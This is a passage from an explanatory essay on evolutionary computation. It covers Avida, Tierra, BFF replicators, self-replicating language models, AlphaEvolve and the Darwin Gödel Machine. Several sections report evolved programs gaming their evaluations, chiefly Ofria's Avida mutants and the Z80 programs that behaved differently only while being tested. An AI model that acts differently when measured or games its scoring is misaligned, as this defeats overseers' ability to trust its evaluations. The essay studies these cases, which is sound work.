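Designers can often get the behaviour they wanted by correcting a flawed score. Researchers eventually closed the loopholes in GenProg's tests, and the system went on to produce real repairs. But a corrected score can also have a loophole, as Krcah's second one did. When William Punch was searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists who had supplied the energy model corrected it, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

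Charles Ofria had to make two corrections in an experiment with Avida. He wanted to study how programs become robust to mutation, so he had to stop them from getting faster at copying themselves. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test, and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

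The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs and copied quickly the rest of the time. Ofria changed the test to use random inputs, like those in the normal environment, but copying rates still rose. The programs now varied at random whether they performed the tasks that earned extra speed. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

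Ofria wrote a rule that tested mutants and deleted those that were fast while being measured. The otherwise fast programs that survived were those that happened to be slow during the test, though none of these programs had any notion of a test. It took Ofria some time to work out what his rule was doing.

Corrections therefore make premise 4 hold only after the fact. Once a designer has closed a loophole, the results may match the request. But the designer learned about the loophole by running the algorithm, and could not have listed it in advance.

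### How much the anecdotes prove

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and kept 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts are first-hand, since the contributors described their own work and became co-authors, but they were also responding to a request for surprises.

One sound case is enough to refute the claim that selection can return only what the designer foresaw. The 90 submissions can't be used to estimate how often selection returns something unforeseen, because nobody knows how many experiments they came from. They would represent 9% of 1,000 experiments but less than 0.1% of 100,000. The true number of surprises could also be much higher than 90, since researchers usually fix such problems and leave them out of their papers.

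Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may be right, but a collection like theirs cannot establish this. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, but that would still rely on memory and self-report. It would be better to choose a set of experiments before anyone knows the results and have the researchers write down their predictions, which would also guard against hindsight bias.

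Stories can also become exaggerated when retold. The collection says that Thompson's circuit worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions, but Thompson measured a working range of 10°C. His paper and Bird and Layzell's are better evidence than the anecdotes because they describe tests of how the circuits worked.

These results are also old. Thompson's circuit dates from 1996, the radio from 2002 and the flight antenna from 2006, and the collection appeared in 2018. They still show that evolutionary methods can produce unforeseen solutions, but they are a poor guide to what those methods can do in 2026, because the populations were small and a desktop computer ran Thompson's whole experiment.

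### Whether the results were implicit in the set-up

A sceptic can still say that all these results were implicit in the set-up, because the chip could always couple signals between neighbouring cells and the fitness function always gave points for amplified noise. This objection is right under some of the three meanings of "planned", but not all of them.

| Result | Did the set-up allow it? | Did the designers foresee how it would work? | Did they want it? |
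|---|---|---|---|
| Tone circuit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Radio | Yes | No | No |
| ST5 antenna | Yes | The type of antenna, but not its shape | Yes |
| Aircraft brake | Yes | No | No |
| Elbow-walking robot | Yes | No | Yes |

The set-up allowed everything that happened, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict a result, because the set-up also allowed every genome that the algorithm never produced.

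The designers could have foreseen some of these results more easily than others. A careful programmer could have checked Feldt's simulator for numbers too large to store. But Thompson explains that designing his circuit on paper would require equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon involved. Engineers avoid this by dividing a system into parts and restricting how the parts can affect one another. Those restrictions make ordinary circuits predictable, and Thompson had deliberately removed them.

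Samuel's argument that a machine's apparent intentions all come from its programmer fits the radio quite well. Layzell decided to reward signal strength, and the radio resulted from that decision and the equipment on his bench. But he had no reason beforehand to expect that his circuits might pick up radio signals.

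## Self-replicating programs that evolve without a set goal

Thompson, Layzell and the antenna engineers each wrote a formula that determined which designs the computer would copy. Other researchers leave out the formula, fill part of a computer's memory with programs that copy themselves, and let them run. Premise 4, that selection rewards only what the programmer asked for, is hard to apply here because the programmer asked for no particular result.

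Selection still happens, because memory and processor time are limited. Suppose one kind of program takes 800 instructions to copy itself and another takes 600. Both get equal processor time, and whenever memory fills up, the system deletes programs at random. In the time it takes each program to run 2,400 instructions, the slower kind doubles three times and the faster kind four times. Random deletion removes the same share of each kind on average, so the ratio of fast to slow copiers doubles. After ten such periods, a population that began half and half has about 1,000 fast copiers for every slow one, even though nobody scored the programs. A program can also gain by copying itself more accurately, by being shorter, or by using another program's code.

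### How Tierra works

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, the best-known system of this kind. Tom Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, argued that selection in a simulation can never be as creative as in nature if the simulation's author sets the criteria in advance. He expected freely evolving programs to find ways of exploiting one another that people would never think of.

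Tierra's programs run on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Ray chose this partly for safety, because programs that evolved in real machine code might turn into viruses that were hard to eradicate. He also thought that almost any mutation in real machine code would break the program. He was probably too pessimistic, because Schulte and colleagues later found that about 40% of the assembly-code mutants they tried still passed the tests.

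The virtual machine has 32 instructions, one for each pattern of five bits, so every mutation produces a valid instruction. Ray kept the number this small by leaving numerical addresses out of the language. A jump in ordinary machine code includes the address of its destination, and a mutation in that number sends the program to the wrong place. Tierra uses addressing by template instead. Each jump instruction is followed by a short pattern of two kinds of blank instruction, which we can write as 0 and 1. The machine searches memory in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, with the 0s and 1s swapped, and continues from there. A jump followed by 0001, for example, leads to the nearest 1110. Ray took the idea from molecules, which bind to each other because their shapes match.

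This search can run past the end of a program into neighbouring programs. A program in Tierra can read and run code anywhere in memory, but it can write only to its own block and to a second block it reserves for its offspring.

Ray wrote one program by hand, the ancestor, which has 80 instructions. It copies itself as follows:

1. It finds the templates that mark its beginning (1111) and its end (1110).
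2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
3. It reserves a block of memory of that length.
4. It calls its copy procedure, which has the template 1100 and copies one instruction at a time into the new block.
5. It runs a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy a processor of its own, and returns to step 3.

The program takes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one. Ray originally wrote it to debug the simulator and gave it no function apart from copying itself.

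Variation comes from three sources. The system flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, so about 3% to 8% of the ancestor's offspring start with a copying error. It also flips a random bit in memory about once every 10,000 instructions that programs run. Finally, most instructions occasionally give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

When programs fill 80% of the memory, a part of the system called the reaper starts to remove them. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper removes the program at the top. A program moves up a place when it causes an error, so faulty programs tend to be removed sooner. The reaper frees a removed program's memory but leaves its code there until something overwrites it.

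Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that "nothing else was predefined" except the architecture of the computer, but that architecture favoured some programs over others. The reaper penalised programs that caused errors, and Ray could set how much processor time a program received for its length, which let him favour short programs, long programs or neither. He did not use a fitness function to select for a particular result, but he still had a lot of influence over which programs did well.

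### Parasites and what followed them

Programs that were much shorter than the ancestor and could not copy themselves alone usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* how flipping a single bit can produce such a program.

Instruction 42 of the ancestor is the third symbol of 1100, the template for the copy procedure. If a mutation changes it to 1, the template becomes 1110, which marks the end of a program. A program with this mutation calculates its length as 45 instead of 80, so its offspring gets only the first 45 instructions. The offspring can still measure itself and reserve memory, but it has no copy procedure.

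When the short program calls the copy procedure, the machine finds no matching template in the program's own code and searches further. If there is a complete program nearby, usually within 200 to 400 instructions, the machine runs that program's copy procedure. The procedure copies whatever the current processor's registers point to, which is the short program. Ray called the short program a parasite and the other its host. The host loses nothing directly, but it must compete for memory with a program that takes fewer steps to copy.

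Other programs then evolved that did well in the presence of parasites, and further kinds followed.

| Instructions | Ray's name for it | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | With its own code |
| 45 | Parasite | With a host's copy procedure |
| 79 | Immune host | With its own code; the 45-instruction parasite soon died out around it |
| 51 | Parasite | With the copy procedure of the immune host |
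| 80 | Hyper-parasite | With its own code, and with parasites' processors |
| 61 | Social hyper-parasite | Only next to similar programs |
| 27 | Cheater | By capturing processors that social programs pass to each other |

Ray could not say how the 79-instruction programs resisted parasites, but he worked out what the hyper-parasite did. It differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite's processor ran the hyper-parasite's copy procedure, the procedure jumped to the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop instead of returning to the parasite. The loop reset the registers to the hyper-parasite's location and length, and from then on the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite.

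Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of similar programs. The 61-instruction programs could then work with shorter templates, because each relied on a template at the end of its neighbour to find its own beginning. Cheater programs sat between these programs and captured the processor as it passed from one to the next. The sequence took about a billion instructions.

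In another run, Ray examined a program that had evolved after 15 billion instructions. The ancestor's copying loop has six steps. Four do the copying and keep count, one tests whether the copying is finished, and one jumps back to the start. The evolved program repeated the four copying and counting steps three times before each jump, so it took 14 steps to copy three instructions, where the ancestor took 18. Human programmers use the same technique and call it unrolling the loop.

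Ray made parasitism possible by letting programs run each other's code. He wrote that the design of the system determines whether relationships such as parasitism can occur, though he published this after he had seen the parasites. We can't be sure that he hadn't considered the possibility before they appeared. But Samuel's argument that a machine's apparent aims follow from its programmer's is difficult to apply to the parasites, because Ray had not set a goal that would lead to a 45-instruction program without a copy procedure.

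### Starting without an ancestor

Because Ray wrote the ancestor, one could still object that the ability to self-replicate was planned. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that started without a hand-written ancestor. The main system held 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Its language, BFF, extends a deliberately minimal language called Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. They move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or form loops.

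In each round, or epoch, the system pairs the programs at random, joins each pair into a 128-byte string and runs it. The instructions act on this string, so a program can overwrite parts of itself or its partner. The system then cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the population. The system itself never copies or scores programs.

Self-replicating programs took over the population within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. One of them copied itself backwards, which worked because its code was a palindrome.

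The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the population. They calculated how many bits per byte would be needed based only on how often each byte occurs, then subtracted how many a compressor needed. They call the difference high-order entropy. For random bytes, both figures are about eight, so the difference is close to 0. If every program is a copy of one program made of 64 different bytes, the first figure is six, but a compressor can store the program once and refer back to it, so it needs almost no bits per byte and the difference is close to 6.

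The researchers also turned mutation off and paired the programs in a fixed pattern, so that no new randomness entered after the start. A replicator still took over in about half of these runs. To find out how often the random starting programs already included a replicator, they stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs, and a replicator had taken over in only three. That is probably an undercount, since a handwritten replicator took over in only 22% of the runs where they planted one. But even five times as many would be far fewer than the 400 takeovers in the longer runs. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

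The choice of programming language strongly affected whether replicators appeared. SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, produced none even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in it took 60 bytes. A variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator also produced none. When the researchers planted a replicator in either language, it often took over, so the difficulty was in getting the first one.

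### How hard the first replicator is to find

Two of the same researchers later revised the conclusion about self-modification. A takeover shows that a replicator has spread, but not when the first one appeared. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a test for single replicators. It runs a program with random partners for five generations, repeats this several times, and checks how many of the program's bytes survive. They then used a variant of BFF to compare how many programs different methods had to go through to find a replicator.

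| Method | Programs tested per replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, every value equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that programs write shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers 64 bytes apart, at the same place in each program. Interaction beat completely random bytes by a factor of about six, but random search was much faster once people chose the bytes sensibly. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions John Koza's similar finding that random search can find self-replicating programs in the language Lisp.

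Interaction was still necessary for replicators to take over. When Knierim and colleagues blocked programs from building longer strings from pieces that earlier programs had copied, replicators still appeared but did not spread through the population.

Dembski and Marks's measure estimates how much the designers helped. A blind search that succeeds once in 29 million attempts needs about 24.8 bits of information. The choice of bytes in the last row of the table provides log₂(29,000,000/94,000), or about 8.3 bits. The remaining 16.5 bits came from chance, which is feasible for a computer that can test 94,000 programs. A short replicator in a suitable language is therefore rare, but a random search can find one, so a population can start evolving without anyone writing the first replicator.

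### Copying and arithmetic in the same 32 bytes

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, also started from random bytes, but rewarded programs for solving a problem. They ran 524,288 programs, each made of 32 bytes of machine code for the Z80, a real microprocessor. They divided the programs into 32 groups, or niches, and gave each a different polynomial to calculate.

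Before two programs interacted, the system tested one of them on three inputs. The interaction went ahead with a probability of up to 1 if the program got all three right, and 0.3 if it didn't. The system then joined the two programs and ran them, as in BFF. Passing the test gave a program more opportunities to copy itself, but it still had to do the copying. A program that could copy itself would soon overwrite one that calculated its polynomial perfectly but couldn't copy itself.

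The first replicators to spread used a long chain of instructions that moved two bytes at a time into the partner's memory. The chain took up all 32 bytes and left no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved polynomials fell as these replicators spread. Later replicators used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. They can copy themselves with four bytes, leaving 28 for other uses. These replicators took over, and the number of solved polynomials rose.

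LDIR replicators withstand mutation better, so they also took over without the arithmetic test, though more slowly. When the researchers disabled LDIR and two related instructions, a third type of replicator evolved that copied one byte at a time in a loop. The researchers rewarded arithmetic and did not specify how programs should copy themselves, but the reward changed how fast one copying method replaced another.

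The researchers also reduced the chance of interaction for programs that took many steps to pass the test. Most programs adapted by stopping as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that stopped early only during the test. The test placed its input in register D of the processor, so D was usually above zero. During interactions, D always started at zero. A program that stopped when D was above zero saved steps in the test and could still copy itself afterwards. The researchers had not meant D to distinguish the two situations, just as Ofria had not meant his test inputs in Avida to distinguish them.

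In a comparison run, the system copied programs exactly, so they did not need their own copying code. These programs solved more of the hard polynomials than the self-replicating ones did, so an engineer who only wants polynomials solved would do better with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm.

### Language models that copy a text

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested whether a language model can be a self-replicating program. In his main experiments, the genome is a string of text and not the model's weights. One generation works like this:

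1. A computer runs the text as a Python program, which builds a new language model.
2. The program trains the new model on the same text until the model can reproduce it.
3. The computer prompts the new model with the phrase "Let there be life!" and records what it writes.
4. The recorded text is the genome of the next generation.

The text serves once as instructions and once as data to copy, like the tape in von Neumann's machine. Mutations arise in step 3, where a language model assigns a probability to every possible next byte and the computer draws one at random according to those probabilities. A well-trained model assigns nearly all the probability to the correct byte, but the computer occasionally draws another.

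The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the study's ancestor programs, and Hintze reviewed the code. The first ancestor had 1,791 bytes. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. If the errors were independent, the error rate would be about one byte in 5,400. All the mutants died, because nearly every byte was working code. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer copies but never runs. A mutation that changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment was harmless, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

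To see whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze built a deliberately poor one. Its model was very small and learned slowly, so only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. The settings for its size and training came from 48 short lines that mutations could alter without breaking the program. Each of the 100 models in the population had the same amount of computation and could use whatever remained after its own training to produce offspring. The computer drew the next generation at random from all the offspring.

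After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which merged two lines of settings and disabled both. One made the model slightly larger, and the other made it learn faster.

Selection did improve the replicator, but this was a single population, and the objection fits the result fairly well. Those 48 lines were in the genome so that mutations could adjust the settings, and they did. In an earlier attempt, which went less according to plan, Hintze had chosen parents by how quickly they replicated, and a mutant appeared that barely trained its model. It supplied 99 of the 100 parents in generation 17, but its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Replication speed was an ordinary fitness function, and a program could score well on it without producing offspring that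 could reproduce. Counting only offspring that can themselves reproduce prevents this.

These models had at most about 1.2 million weights and stored little beyond their own genome. Hintze also tried the method on Qwen3-0.6B, a small general-purpose model with 600 million weights, which had to train its offspring on text it generated. After about two days of computing on a high-end processor, the offspring copied the genome well, but on standard tests its advantage over guessing was only about a third of its parent's.

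### Measuring open-ended evolution

The strongest evidence for the objection is that these systems tend to stop producing new adaptations. Ray believed that Tierra had achieved open-ended evolution, which never settles into a fixed repertoire, but his longest runs give reason to doubt this. In runs whose rules favoured neither short nor long programs, genomes of about 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within one or two million more. Particular lengths within this new range kept replacing one another, but Ray never saw these populations move to a clearly different range.

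Counting new genomes is a poor way to measure new adaptations, because mutation constantly produces new genomes and most soon disappear. In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed evolutionary activity statistics to distinguish the two. They assumed that if something persists in a population for much longer than expected by chance, selection is probably keeping it there.

A researcher first decides what to count, such as genomes. Each genome *i* has an activity counter,

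*a*ᵢ(*t*) = Δᵢ(1) + Δᵢ(2) + … + Δᵢ(*t*),

where Δᵢ is 1 at each check when the genome is present and 0 when it is absent. To find out how long genomes last by luck, the researcher runs a second population, the neutral shadow, with the same numbers of births, deaths and mutations but with parents and victims chosen at random. A genome in the real population counts as an adaptation once its activity exceeds what the shadow produces.

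Suppose that no genome in the shadow lasts more than eight checks. The real population contains three genomes:

| Genome | Present at checks | First exceeds 8 | Activity at check 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 40 | Check 9 | 40 |
| B | 12 to 40 | Check 20 | 29 |
| C | 21 to 26 | Never | Extinct |

Genome C is the newest, but it doesn't count as an adaptation. No new adaptation appears after check 20, even though the total activity of the surviving genomes rises by two at every check and reaches 69 at check 40. So a rising total isn't enough on its own, and neither is a steady supply of new adaptations if they only replace old ones. Bedau and Packard require both for unbounded evolution.

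In 1997 they and two colleagues compared the fossil record with artificial systems, including Evita, a simpler relative of Tierra. They concluded that systems like Tierra lack the open-ended pattern found in the fossil record. Evita has no parasites, so the comparison may be unfair to Tierra. But Russell Standish later measured the information content of Tierra's own programs and did not find that their complexity grew.

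The statistics also have a weakness, since they measure how long something lasts rather than what it does. Two genomes that behave identically can count as two adaptations, and a remarkable program that appears once and dies out counts as none. The results also depend on whether the researcher counts genomes, instructions or some other feature.

Ray's earlier parasites were unplanned even if the system later reached a plateau. But a plateau gives the objection some practical support, because someone who has watched such a system long enough may have seen most of what it will do.

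### Why evolution levels off

One likely cause is that Tierra offers its programs little to adapt to. They compete only for memory and processor time, and once they copy themselves efficiently, change comes mainly from other programs, as it did for a while from parasites.

Copying errors may also limit complexity. At one error per 1,000 copied instructions, about 92% of copies of an 80-instruction program are error-free, compared with 45% for an 800-instruction program. Copying errors can't be the whole explanation, because genomes grew beyond 23,000 instructions in one run that favoured long programs. Many errors in those genomes were presumably neutral.

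Cicala and colleagues give the Z80 programs' fixed length of 32 bytes as one reason for the limit on what evolved. Isolating populations from one another was another obstacle. When each polynomial had its own separate population of 524,288 programs, the populations solved at most 15 of the 32 polynomials, all among the simplest. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference, probably because a program with a nearly correct output can still need very different code. Programs solved many more polynomials with 32 connected niches, in which 5% of partners came from anywhere in the population. A solution to an easy polynomial could then spread to another niche and become the starting point for a harder one.

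Variety kept the populations improving for longer, which is progress on the plateau problem. But the researchers had supplied all 32 tasks, and the programs did not create new ones for each other as Tierra's parasites had. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw successive generations of replicators displace each other, and leave open how much complexity such systems can produce.

Selection can also remove the variation that evolution depends on. In another experiment, Hintze used each model's weights as its genome. Each model wrote a program that copied its weights with small random changes. It also wrote a controller for a simple block-catching task, and the controller's performance determined the model's fitness. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, starting from a controller that was right in 50% of trials. The average success rate rose only to between 57% and 60%, while harmful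 mutations accumulated. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out.

Twelve populations at that rate survived in a different way. Mutations had turned part of the line that changed the weights into a comment, so the computer no longer ran it. Models with this defect spread because none of their offspring had harmful mutations. Their copies were now exact, as all software copies are according to premise 1, and these populations stopped evolving.

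## Language models as the source of mutations

In Hintze's main experiments, language models changed their genomes only through copying errors. An evolutionary algorithm can also use a language model to rewrite programs deliberately, in place of random edits. Researchers call these changes mutations, though they aren't mutations in the strict sense because the model is prompted to improve the program.

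Joel Lehman and others at OpenAI introduced the idea of using a language model to mutate code in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), where a model trained on code rewrote programs that build simulated walking robots. Google DeepMind applied the idea to mathematics in 2023 with a system called FunSearch. Google DeepMind (2025) calls FunSearch the first demonstration that language models can write code that helps to discover new, provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem. FunSearch evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines, while its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files.

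### The loop

AlphaEvolve's loop, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, comes to this:

```
repeat:
    choose a parent program and a few others from the database
    write a prompt with their code, their scores and the task
    ask a language model for changes to the parent
    apply the changes to a copy of the parent
    run the new program and score it
    store the program and its score in the database
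```

The user supplies the scoring function and a starting program, and marks the parts of the code that may change. The starting program must run, but it can be very crude.

In one example, the task is to improve a program that learns to classify images. The prompt contains the current program, which is right 86.2% of the time, an earlier one that was right 79.6% of the time, and a request for a new idea. The model outputs a short explanation and a set of edits, each giving the exact lines to find and their replacements. The edits increase the number of processing blocks in the network from three to six and switch to a training method that discourages large weights. A random operator that changes one instruction at a time would almost never make those edits together.

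In Avida and GenProg, the score affected which programs the algorithm copied, but not how the mutation operators changed them. In AlphaEvolve, the score also influences the changes, because it is in the prompt. Chance still plays a part, as it did in Hintze's experiments, so the same prompt can lead to different programs.

### AlphaEvolve's tests and results

AlphaEvolve tests each new program on small, easy cases first and moves on to harder ones only if the program does well. The user can ask for several scores, and a separate language model can grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity. The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one, partly by dividing them into separate subpopulations. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, write the changes. Flash is faster and produces more of them, while Pro occasionally produces a better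 one.

Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

AlphaEvolve also improved Google's own computing. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another program gave a 23% speedup to a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve therefore slightly sped up the training of the family of models that write its mutations. Outsiders can check the mathematical results, but they have to rely on Google's report of the savings.

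Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of their system mattered by removing them one at a time on two problems, matrix multiplication and the touching spheres. One version had no evolution, so the model received the same starting program every time. Others left out the background information in the prompt or, for matrix multiplication only, used a single small model. Every change made the results clearly worse for the same amount of computing. None of these tests replaced the language model with random edits.

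### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square grids of 16 numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 numbers in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

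Every method of this type has the same form. Call the numbers in the two matrices *a*₁ to *a*₁₆ and *b*₁ to *b*₁₆, and those in the answer *c*₁ to *c*₁₆. Multiplication number *r* multiplies a weighted sum of the *a*'s by a weighted sum of the *b*'s, and each *c* is a weighted sum of the results:

*m*ᵣ = (Σ *u*ᵣᵢ *a*ᵢ) × (Σ *v*ᵣⱼ *b*ⱼ)  and  *c*ₖ = Σ *w*ᵣₖ *m*ᵣ.

A method with 48 multiplications is a list of 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights. It is correct if the weights satisfy 4,096 equations, one for each choice of *i*, *j* and *k*. In each equation, the sum over *r* of *u*ᵣᵢ *v*ᵣⱼ *w*ᵣₖ must equal 1 if the product *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ belongs in *c*ₖ, and 0 otherwise.

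For 56 years, nobody had found a method of this form that used fewer than 49 multiplications for ordinary or complex numbers. An earlier AI system had reached 47, but only for an arithmetic with two numbers, in which 1 + 1 = 0. Other methods use fewer than 49, but they can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

AlphaEvolve mutated a program that searches for the weights, rather than the weights themselves. The program starts from random values and adjusts them little by little to reduce the errors in the equations. The researchers supplied a standard program of this kind and scored each new version by the smallest number of multiplications for which it found a solution, and by how often it reached that number from different random starts.

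Fifteen mutations produced the final program. They made the random starting values smaller, added noise to help the search escape dead ends, and added penalties for very large weights. Another penalty pulled the weights towards whole and half numbers. Without it, a search like this can end with a weight of 0.4998 where the exact solution needs 0.5. The model wrote this penalty to serve an aim the researchers had planned, since they had asked for such solutions in the prompt.

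The scoring program rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number, then tested whether the equations held exactly. Anyone can repeat this test on the weights that DeepMind published, so checking the solution doesn't require trusting the model. The percentage reduction in multiplications grows when the method is applied repeatedly. For complex matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six rounds take about 12% fewer multiplications than six rounds of the 49-multiplication method.

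The researchers wanted a method with fewer than 49 multiplications, so they wrote a score that rewarded such a method. They did not know whether one existed or what its 2,304 weights would be.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve's language models improve other programs, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the new version will be better. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

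The genome is the code of a coding agent, which is a program that lets a language model read, write and run software. The language model's weights never change. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. Each new agent arises as follows:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
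3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes that change to its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working offspring. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has *n* working offspring, its weight in the draw is

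1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no offspring and 0.1 if it has four. An agent with no offspring that solves only 20% of its tasks has a weight of about 0.05, so even a poor agent has some chance of becoming a parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, while the first agent solved 20%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file and replace short pieces of text. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best.

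Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system. The Polyglot scores here are for a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive hardly improved, because one bad change hampered every later agent. In the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, much as some Avida lineages went through harmful mutations before evolving EQU.

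Some of the full system's advantage may come from higher spending, since a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7%.

The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. But when Zhang and colleagues put other models into the agent evolved on Polyglot, its advantage over the first agent was only about one percentage point.

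Changes written by a language model can also break working code. Only 51.3% of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code at a basic level. Nearly half of these deliberate changes therefore fit premise 2, that changes to working code only damage it. The archive made up for the failures by keeping the earlier versions.

### Successors in 2026

Later systems have made AlphaEvolve's method cheaper and more widely available. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for packing circles, at a cost of $28. The system is a single Python script that keeps only the best program and prompts a model to improve it, with no database. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports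 that a system based on an open-source version of AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds in a problem about grids of zeros and ones.

Not all of these records needed evolution. AlphaEvolve found a tighter packing of hexagons, but *ImprovEvolve* (2026) notes that commercial optimisation software has since set records on hexagon packing and several similar problems.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. People set the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for making changes, and the system could not alter it. Hyperagents, described in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), can edit that procedure as well.

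The most ambitious recent claim is OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, announced on 8 September 2026. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once, shared partial results and built on the promising ones. They took about 88 hours to reach the solution and another 17 to check it in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. Lo and Zhao compare this search to evolution. It did involve variation and selection, but the process OpenAI describes is more like researchers trying different approaches and sharing findings than a population of mutating programs.

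### Random and model-made changes compared

*Evolution through Large Models* compared random mutation with mutation by a language model. The test used a short program that checks whether four bits contain an odd number of ones, with up to five bugs added, and a single mutation had to fix all of them. As the number of bugs rose, the success rate of random mutation fell exponentially, while the language model's fell much less. Like Friedberg's learning machine, random mutation must get every repair right at once by luck. A model that has learned what working code looks like can correct several related mistakes together.

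That task was small and artificial. A rougher comparison is the number of programs that different systems had to test. The Avida populations with all nine rewards tested about 12 million genomes each. FunSearch took millions of samples from its language model, AlphaEvolve needs thousands, and the Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 new agents in a run. These systems did different tasks, and a random mutation costs almost nothing, while testing a new coding agent can cost hundreds of dollars. Even so, 80 random edits to a coding agent would be very unlikely to add a working tool.

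In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues looked at what the models change. They recorded 121 runs of four systems on 16 mathematical and programming tasks, with 100 rounds in each run. A language model then sorted every edit into one or more of nine types. In a sample of 200 edits, the model's labels agreed well with a person's.

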